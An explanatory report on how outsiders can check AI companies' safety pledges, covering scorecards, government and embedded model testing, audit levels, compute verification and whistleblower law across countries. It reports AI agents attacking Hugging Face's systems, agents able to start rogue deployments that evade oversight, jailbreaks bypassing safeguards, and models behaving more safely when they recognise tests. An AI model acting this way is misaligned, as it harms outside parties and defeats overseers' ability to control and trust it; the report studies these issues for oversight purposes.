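The institute said each of its ratings for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". To make the comparison fairer, its staff had given reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. Chinese law already requires companies to label AI-generated content and to have many public services assessed before launch, so a Chinese company has less reason to promise these things voluntarily. Reviewers seem to have given some credit for what the law requires. They could give little credit for testing whether models help with weapons, because no binding national rule in China specifically covers the risks of frontier models.

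Credit for doing what the law requires is little help in judging whether to believe a pledge. A company that labels its images to comply with the law has shown that it obeys the law, which is good for users, but not that it would keep a promise it could legally break.

Some of the American lead in safety frameworks may also reflect the regulatory environment. The institute notes that all five American companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Anthropic's procedures for reporting incidents, for example, follow California's law and the EU AI Act.

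Mistral AI's grade is a poor test of European regulation. The company signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice but has published no safety framework. Since the Code lets a company show its full framework only to the AI Office, Mistral AI may have one that the reviewers could not see. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission gained the power to impose fines.

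### Compliance with the Seoul commitments

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. By June 2026, all five American companies in the index had published one. Zhipu and Mistral AI had not, almost 16 months after the deadline. Outside the index, South Korea's Naver, the UAE's G42 and Canada's Cohere have also published frameworks.

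Alibaba and DeepSeek broke no promise here because they never signed, although Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit.

In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* made the stronger claim that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. That was still true of Zhipu in June 2026, at least for the framework commitment. But the claim covers only three companies, Zhipu and two that joined later, MiniMax and 01.AI. The article also called global compliance "patchy", and Mistral AI's lack of a framework supports that.

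It is much harder to tell whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. The index describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google and xAI as still in progress. At least some of these descriptions come from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), an earlier version of the same table, cited xAI's own survey response that it had substantially implemented its framework, and described the extent of Meta's work as "not clear". In 2026 Meta answered the survey and xAI didn't, and their descriptions changed accordingly. These changes don't prove that either company treated its framework differently.

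### Compliance with the Chinese commitments

No independent group publishes a comparable scorecard for the Chinese commitments of December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry think tank that announced the commitments, is the main body that follows up on them.

In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several research institutions released an expanded version of the commitments, which the Chinese security news site Secrss reproduced in *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). It adds a commitment to international cooperation and a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields". AI Frontiers called this a second round of commitments and found DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from it. A reader replied online that no company had signed the new version because it was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had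 just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

The reader seems to be right about the signatures. Members of a network of research institutions launched the new version, and the announcement lists no companies as signatories, so DeepSeek's absence does not suggest that it had changed its mind. The document sets out seven commitments, which it describes as a code of conduct. The work plan is in the accompanying announcement, where CAICT says it will work with the companies on disclosure and testing.

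If DeepSeek published an account of its safety practices within seven months of signing, it deserves some credit, because Commitment V requires companies to disclose them. But the account would be self-reported, and CAICT listed testing and verification among its next steps, which suggests that nobody had yet systematically checked what the companies reported. The disclosures also did not amount to a safety framework, since the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu a year later.

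A notice from China's internet regulator, which the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) summarised in July 2026, gives some concrete examples of what these companies have done:

- DeepSeek built software into its data collection that looks for anomalies. This fits Commitment III, under which companies promise to detect "data poisoning", when someone plants harmful material in the data that trains a model.
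- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its system for recognising known content by digital fingerprint.
- Zhipu built a model that moderates content in several media.

These measures are real, but they concern data and content, and none sets a point at which a company would hold back a dangerous model. They also come from a government campaign in which officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, so the companies may have adopted the measures to satisfy the regulator rather than to keep their promises to the alliance.

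### When silence should count against a company

Economists have an argument for treating a company's silence as bad news. A company that can easily prove it has good safety practices will do so, because it wants the credit. Companies with fairly good practices then disclose theirs too, so that nobody mistakes them for the worst, and eventually only the worst stay silent. This argument, known as "unravelling", makes the zeros in the White House study look more reasonable.

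The argument depends on companies benefiting from disclosure, and that benefit may vary by country. Suppose that in each of two countries, 100 companies have an insider threat programme and 100 do not. In Country A, customers and journalists ask about such programmes, so 80 of the 100 companies with a programme disclose it publicly. In Country B, companies report mainly to a regulator, and only 20 do.

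| | Silent companies with a programme | Silent companies without one | Chance that a silent company has a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Country B | 80 | 100 | 44% |

A scorecard would give every silent company a zero, but silence is much weaker evidence against a company in Country B. China probably resembles Country B more than the United States does, because a Chinese developer's most important reader is often an official who can demand its documents in private.

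Language may add to the problem, because a company with a large English-speaking communications team can easily fill in an American non-profit's survey and publish documents that its reviewers will find. But language can't excuse every silent Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that Zhipu answered the survey in July 2025, when Anthropic, Google and Meta did not.

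The choice of pledges also works against Chinese companies. Three of the index's indicators cover the Seoul commitments, the EU Code of Practice and a reporting scheme run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China, but none covers the Chinese commitments. Reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing relevant commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".

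Publishing how a company guards its model weights might help someone steal them. The White House study still counted silence about weight security as a failure, so a company with excellent but secret defences would lose points. The institute left weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose enough to judge it.

### The graders and their views

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to restrict advanced AI, and its index partly rewards companies for agreeing. One indicator records whether a company's leaders endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and a third covers its position on AI safety laws. The third is the easiest to defend, since a company that lobbies against a law enforcing its own promises gives outsiders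 a reason to doubt those promises.

The reviewers have strong views too. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's website. Sneha Revanur, another reviewer, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel of economists or software engineers might have judged the same evidence quite differently.

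There is little sign that these views produced a simple national or personal bias. xAI received an F even though Musk was an early supporter of the institute. The indicator for endorsing the superintelligence statement favoured a Chinese company, Zhipu, whose chief executive was the only leader of the nine companies to endorse it. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, but individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether he judged Chinese companies differently from his colleagues.

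A more serious problem with using the index to judge pledges is that it can reward a well-written framework more than a kept promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+. By July 2026 the grade had risen to a B-, although Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in between. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for dropping the pledge but judged its framework the most detailed of the five that companies had published. A reader who saw only the grades might think Anthropic's promises had become more reliable.

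The index also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same summer that OpenAI's models broke into outside systems. The ranking may still be right, since other companies may have tested less and noticed less, but a high grade for testing did not mean that the tests were safe. The reviewers had spotted a related weakness in OpenAI's testing, since outsiders finished testing its model only after the company was using it widely internally.

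### Country or company?

The American companies' lead over the Chinese companies is probably not just luck. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight American and Chinese scores, and only three of them give a total as low as that of the three Chinese companies.

That still doesn't show that being Chinese caused the low scores, because the companies differ in other ways. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral AI are all known for open-weight models, while the three leaders keep their best models closed. The institute also included some companies partly for regional balance or continuity. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies, and a developer with weaker models has less reason to test them for catastrophic risks.

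Scores differ more among American companies than between the American and Chinese averages. Anthropic scored 2.01 points more than xAI, almost twice the gap between the two averages. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the American average falls to 0.99, not far above China's 0.74. A company's rank can also change quickly while its country stays the same. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

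The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, so answering tracks rank more closely than nationality does. The pattern is fragile, because Zhipu scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which did not answer. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may give reviewers more to reward. The index doesn't show which explanation is right, and it includes only one European company, too few to estimate a European effect. Adding Naver, Samsung, G42, Cohere, Tencent and Baidu would help more to separate the effects of country and company than grading the present nine more finely.

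## Direct tests: what outsiders can and cannot check

Scorecard grades depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. Someone who can run a model can test how it behaves without relying on the company's account. But many safety promises concern what happens inside the company, and running the model reveals little about that.

### What a broken promise leaves behind

| Promise | What would show a breach | Who could obtain it | Can the public check? |
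|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No document by the deadline | Anyone | Yes |
| Test models before release | Test records that are missing or dated after the release | Staff, auditors, regulators | Rarely |
| Refuse dangerous requests | The model helps | Anyone who can use the model | Yes |
| Secure model weights | Weak controls, or stolen weights in use elsewhere | Staff, security auditors, intelligence agencies | Almost never |
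| Report incidents | An incident the company knew about and kept quiet | Victims, staff, auditors who can read the logs | Only if someone else reveals it |
| Limit internal use | Records of what AI agents did inside the company | Staff, assessors working on site | No |
| Pause at a threshold | Test results over the threshold, then more training or a release | Staff, auditors, possibly monitors of the company's computing | Only in part |

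Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework, but they may still be unable to check its other promises. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller American frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides. Without a defined threshold, outsiders cannot show that a model has exceeded the company's limits.

**Testing before release.** Outsiders cannot tell from a model whether the company tested it before release. They can run a similar test later and learn whether the model is dangerous, but a company that skipped the test and happened to release a safe model would look the same as one that ran it. The system card lists the tests the company says it ran. To confirm that list, outsiders would need dated internal records or access to the people who ran the tests.

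**Refusing dangerous requests.** Anyone with an account can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and the results so far suggest that no company should promise its model always will. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But it also found that experts needed 40 times as long to get past one model's protections against biological misuse as they did for a model released six months earlier. A company could keep a promise to make its safeguards that hard to bypass, and outsiders could check it, but none of the four group pledges contains such a promise.

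**Securing model weights.** Companies keep their defences secret, so the public sees almost nothing until stolen weights turn up. A competent thief would not publish them, so a theft could go unnoticed.

**Reporting incidents.** An outsider harmed by an incident can confirm that it happened, as Hugging Face could when OpenAI's agents attacked it. But if an agent gets around a restriction without leaving the company's network, the only evidence may be a log that few employees read.

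**Limiting internal use.** Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists. Apollo Research, a British group that studies whether models deceive their developers, thinks this makes tests of finished models inadequate. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

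To show that a company broke a pledge to pause at a threshold, an outsider has to know both that a model reached the threshold and that the company carried on. A release is public, but continued training is not, and the company usually holds the test results. If evaluators find that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, they learn that the company does not have to stop yet, but almost nothing about whether it would stop if it had to.

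### Four levels of access

Someone who tests a model through its public interface sees what customers see, including the effects of any filters the company runs alongside the model. But the company can read the tester's questions, change the model without notice, or close the tester's account.

Downloadable weights remove those problems. The version stays fixed, so other people can repeat a test, and a company that dislikes the result cannot withdraw the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists these advantages and warns that comparisons with closed models should account for how little outsiders can see of those models by comparison. Testers can also examine a downloaded model's inner workings and find out what it could do without its safeguards.

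Access before release lets testers find a problem while the company can still fix it. The company may also lend them versions without safeguards, which they need to measure a closed model's full abilities. Testers usually need the company's permission for both. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that UK AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model or change it, and cannot block a release. A company that disliked its last assessment could therefore decline the next one.

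Outsiders can check a company's promises about its own conduct only if they have access to its staff and records. Auditors can then compare test dates with release dates, read incident logs and ask engineers whether anyone overruled the safety team. But the company chooses which records to show unless a regulator with legal powers is asking.

### An open Chinese model and a closed American one

Suppose a Chinese developer of an open-weight model and an American developer of a closed one both promise that their models will refuse to help with biological weapons. A researcher in Berlin can download the Chinese model, run it on rented computers and publish results that anyone with the same file can repeat. She does not need a source inside the company, and no Chinese censor can take the file back. To test the American model, she depends on an account the company controls. If the company disputes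 her findings, she may be unable to show that the model has not been changed since her tests. America's freer press and stronger courts help her very little in checking this promise.

The advantage does not extend beyond the model itself. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that the developer may still keep its training data, training code and filtering procedures private. The model file does not show whether the developer tested the model before release, how its staff are using the next one, or how well it guards models it has not released. To check promises about these matters, the researcher needs documents and people willing to talk, and she will probably find both more easily in San Francisco than in Hangzhou.

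Open weights also make a promise about refusals harder to keep. Users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse, and the developer cannot monitor or recall their copies, so it can vouch only for the version it published.

The released version of an open-weight model may differ from the one the developer's own customers use. Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, and Agarwal (2026), a little-known auditor, soon used them to compare the two versions. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* tested the company's hosted service with its filter on, and the official weights on another company's computers without the filter. Outsiders could not do this with a closed model. But the hosted version also reasoned before answering and the other did not, so a difference in behaviour could have come from either the filter or the reasoning.

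### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a publicly funded part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

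A gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance, but the publisher was not neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Open weights offer some protection against bias, because a laboratory in Beijing or Paris could rerun the public benchmarks on the same DeepSeek models and report any exaggeration. It could not rerun the private benchmarks.

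Politics can also delay the publication of test results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

UK AISI has less obvious reason to favour American models, though it depends on American companies for deeper access to closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The best open model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before it, a narrower gap than the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025. The open models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests. CAISI had estimated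 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, but it combined results from a broader set of benchmarks.

In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the figures compare the models' abilities, not their protections. Moonshot AI signed none of the four pledges, so a poor result for its safeguards did not break any of them.

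Even a careful test in one language can miss behaviour that appears in another. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Safety refusals could vary in the same way, so a promise that holds in English still needs testing in other languages.

### Evaluators in China

CAICT, the ministry think tank that follows up on the Chinese commitments, also tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round in which companies register their models and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. A company that expects to do badly need not register. CAICT also answers to a ministry whose job includes promoting the industry.

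Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that describes itself as independent of government, monitors American and Chinese models on one platform. At its launch in 2025, the platform covered 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Because it publishes results for both countries, Concordia AI and CAISI are useful checks on each other. But outside evaluators cannot see what any of the 15 developers does with its unreleased models.

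### Testers inside the companies

In February and March 2026, four American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave the American non-profit METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR expects that robustness to increase substantially within months, so even this unusually deep assessment will soon be out of date.

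The companies could not veto the report, but they could remove confidential details, and any of them could have left the pilot without public notice. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their goodwill to run future evaluations.

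In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. It describes the project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

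This fell short of what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the access much more restrictive than his "employee level", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but reached the same view. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a definite finding. Apollo could say this publicly because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits of its work. Without that right, outsiders might have known only that OpenAI had invited in four respected groups.

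More than 100 researchers and others have signed an open letter on how independent such assessors should be. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes that no frontier company own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. Goodfire is an awkward case because its investors include Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a possible catastrophe. Testers who expect danger may search harder for it, which helps them find problems but could make a sceptical company or government doubt their conclusions.

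### Why a clean result proves less than a bad one

Testers can prove that a model is able to carry out an attack by seeing it succeed once, but they can't rule out that ability from a run of failures. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated network is one in ten, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success, and might have honestly reported that the model could not do it. UK AISI has also found that models appear more capable when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that finds no dangerous ability may reflect too little computing power.

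Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Without prompting, however, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often.

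Models that remark on being tested often behave more safely, so their scores may overstate their safety. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Open weights also help with this problem because researchers can look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, instead of relying on what it writes.

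### Graded audits

An audit's value depends on what the auditors could see, and someone reading only the conclusion often cannot tell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear. Several of the paper's many contributors work for groups that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
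|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
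| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident computing records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They did not think either of the top two levels was feasible yet. Level 2 is the lowest level that would do much to make a promise to test before release credible. Auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that staff had followed the release procedure, whereas at level 1 they would largely accept the company's statements without checking them. From level 3 up, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

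The 2026 accord does not specify a level. Cost is a poor excuse for choosing the lowest, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

Other proposals focus on what assessors should report. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have assessors try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims. That would suit pledges well, because "we tested this model before release" is such a claim, but it would also give companies another reason to word their claims vaguely. Assessors also can't make a company act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs'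 safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), wants mandatory repairs and a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks.

### Verification across borders

Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that the leading American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test one another's models before release. Rivals would have a strong incentive to find faults and could check refusals and dangerous abilities well, but they would learn little about whether a competitor had paused training.

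*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring computing to address that harder problem. Suppose an American and a Chinese company agree not to train any model above a certain size. Each company declares the work its chips have done. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers both sides trust and check that the results match. They also use power meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing at the site. Finally, they have to make sure that neither company has an undeclared data centre.

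Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather this evidence:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

The three methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but how well they work depends on whether employees can keep a secret. The three that rely on equipment need much more research, and a determined cheat could probably get around today's versions. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

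Rost doubts that nuclear inspection is a good model for AI, because inspectors can count centrifuges but have no equivalent way to measure what a model can do. Monitoring chips partly avoids this objection by measuring something physical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly uses the amount of computing in training as a proxy, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to verify a full argument that a model is safe. Foreign inspectors could therefore check a pause pledge more easily if it limited computing rather than danger. However, such a limit would stop some harmless models and allow any dangerous one that needed less computing to train.

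## Insiders and journalists: how broken promises come to light

Chip monitoring is still a proposal and embedded assessors have only just started work. So when an AI company breaks a promise about its internal conduct, outsiders usually find out because an employee talks or a victim complains. The employee may lose her job or her shares or, in some countries, be jailed. The risk depends largely on the law where she works.

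### Reporting a broken promise that is legal

Most whistleblower laws cover breaches of law, and breaking a voluntary pledge is often legal. Suppose a company promised its safety team a fifth of its computing power, and an engineer discovers that the team gets a twentieth, though nobody has been harmed. The table shows what she could report in each place without giving her employer a lawful reason to punish her.

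| Place | What staff may report | To whom | Going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Breaches of law, including of the company's own framework; for some safety staff, catastrophic dangers | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Not protected |
| US, federal (bills only) | AI-related breaches of law and "substantial and specific" dangers | Regulators, Congress, managers | Not protected |
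| European Union | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office | Protected under conditions |
| United Kingdom | Breaches of legal obligations; dangers to anyone's health or safety | The employer, listed regulators, on many subjects MPs | Protected under stricter conditions |
| China | Breaches of law | Regulators and official hotlines | Not protected, and sometimes a crime |

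In California, an employee's position depends on where the company wrote the promise down. If the promise is in a large developer's published framework, breaking it violates SB 53, and any employee may report the violation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that employees may also report a materially misleading safety statement, or an incident that the company should have reported to the state.

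If the promise appeared only in a speech, the engineer would probably need a second provision, which covers dangers that break no law. It protects only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear whether that means a few specialists or everyone who works on information security. The danger must also be one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The institute notes that a danger to 49 people would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's law can cover serious harm to one person. The engineer would struggle to show that a shortage of computing power for the safety team threatened more than 50 lives.

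SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't cover some of the people most likely to notice a problem. Developers often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models, but amendments removed contractors from the provisions, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Staff at outside evaluators aren't protected either. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. The anonymous internal channel that the law requires large developers to run may be more useful in practice, because the board gets a quarterly update on the reports made through it.

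Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers may not use contracts or policies to block reports that California's law protects. The law does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, so a confidentiality agreement can still stop an engineer from giving an interview.

No federal law fills these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest proposal so far. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons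 offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Neither proposal had become law by late August, and at the end of September Duball described Congress as deadlocked on AI.

Anthropic's employees gained some federal protection when the company sold shares to the public, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to officials or managers. Reporting a broken promise might qualify if the prospectus had repeated the promise. The Act doesn't protect employees who go to the press. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

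The European Union gives whistleblowers more ways to speak out. Since August 2026, its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office takes anonymous reports online. The Directive also protects contractors, former staff and relatives who work in the same field, and employers cannot make anyone sign these rights away. An employee may go to the press if the authorities fail to act by the deadline, usually three months, or immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public or expects a cover-up.

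The computing promise would still have to connect to EU law, for instance because denying the safety team computing power left the company unable to control a systemic risk. French law also covers a "threat or harm to the general interest", even if no law was broken. On paper, an engineer at Mistral AI in Paris therefore has better protection for exposing a broken pledge than one at OpenAI in San Francisco. But most people who work on frontier models in the West work in California, where the Directive would rarely help them.

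Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law has protected reports of danger to anyone's health or safety since the late 1990s, even when the danger breaks no law. But a tribunal might find a shortage of computing too remote from any actual danger. For the law to protect her if she went to the press, the engineer would normally have to raise the problem internally first or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal would also have to find her choice reasonable.

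China encourages insiders to report lawbreaking to the state. In 2019 the State Council called for whistleblowers to be rewarded and strictly protected, and the market regulator can pay them up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). The internet regulator also runs a hotline. But an official who was told that the computing promise had been broken would have no obvious law to apply, though the ministry behind the industry alliance might take an interest.

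Telling a journalist about a broken pledge would be dangerous for an engineer in China. Chinese law punishes serious breaches of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison, and since 2021 it has had a separate offence of supplying them to foreign organisations. State secrets can include scientific and technological information, and passing them abroad can bring a life sentence. An engineer can't easily know in advance how officials would classify a document about a leading AI model. American law also makes stealing trade secrets a crime, but it exempts anyone who confidentially tells an official or a lawyer about a suspected breach of law.

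### What a press freedom score measures

Reporters Without Borders, a Paris-based group that defends journalists, scores 180 countries and territories each year on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives its 2025 results for places with companies on the pledge lists.

| Country | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 20 | 79 |
| Canada | 21 | 79 |
| France | 25 | 77 |
| United States | 57 | 65 |
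| South Korea | 61 | 64 |
| United Arab Emirates | 164 | 27 |
| China | 178 | 15 |

The scores measure how far journalists can choose, produce and publish news in the public interest without interference or threats. The group counts abuses against journalists and news organisations, and asks specialists more than 100 questions about politics, law, economic pressure, social attitudes and safety. It changed this method in 2022, so the scores are not strictly comparable with the older ones that Toffel and colleagues used in their factory study.

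A national press freedom score covers all kinds of journalism, so it can be a poor guide to coverage of one industry. The United States scores 12 points below France, but American reporters have broken far more stories about AI companies. Most of the companies are American, and large newspapers have reporters who cover little else. The index also omits employees' confidentiality agreements. Even a completely free press may be unable to report a broken promise if everyone who knows about it has agreed not to discuss it.

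China's score is another 50 points lower, a gap too large for quirks in the method to explain. The Communist Party and the state control the main news outlets, and censors can remove stories from the internet within hours.

### How known failures became public

| Failure | Promise at stake | Who knew | How it came out | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | None directly, but they silenced people who might report other broken promises | Executives and departing staff | Leaks to the news site Vox | At least a year |
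| OpenAI's computing for safety | A fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023 | The safety team and executives | Leaks to Fortune | Ten months |
| The Hugging Face attack | Constant oversight of tests | Staff who saw early signs; executives whom staff had warned | The victim, then OpenAI, then leaked emails | About two months from the first signs to disclosure; ten more weeks for the staff warnings |
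| Claude's false police tip | None specific, since the 2026 accord came later | Apparently nobody at first | Anthropic's own review | More than two months |

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The law offered former staff little help, but after Vox published the story on 17 May, press coverage led OpenAI to start releasing them from the agreements within a week.

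A few days later, Fortune reported on OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of the computing it had secured by then to controlling future AI systems, spread over four years. People familiar with the work said that the team never came close to that share and that the company repeatedly refused its requests for computing. OpenAI still had three years to keep the promise, but it had just dissolved the team. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risky conduct that was still legal.

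The coverage also changed company policy. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published its full whistleblowing policy. A year later the institute judged Meta's policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". The best-known example is that of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive. After she published a critical memoir in 2025, Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her promoting it. The book became a bestseller anyway, but employees deciding whether to speak may give more weight to what happened to her than to the book's success.

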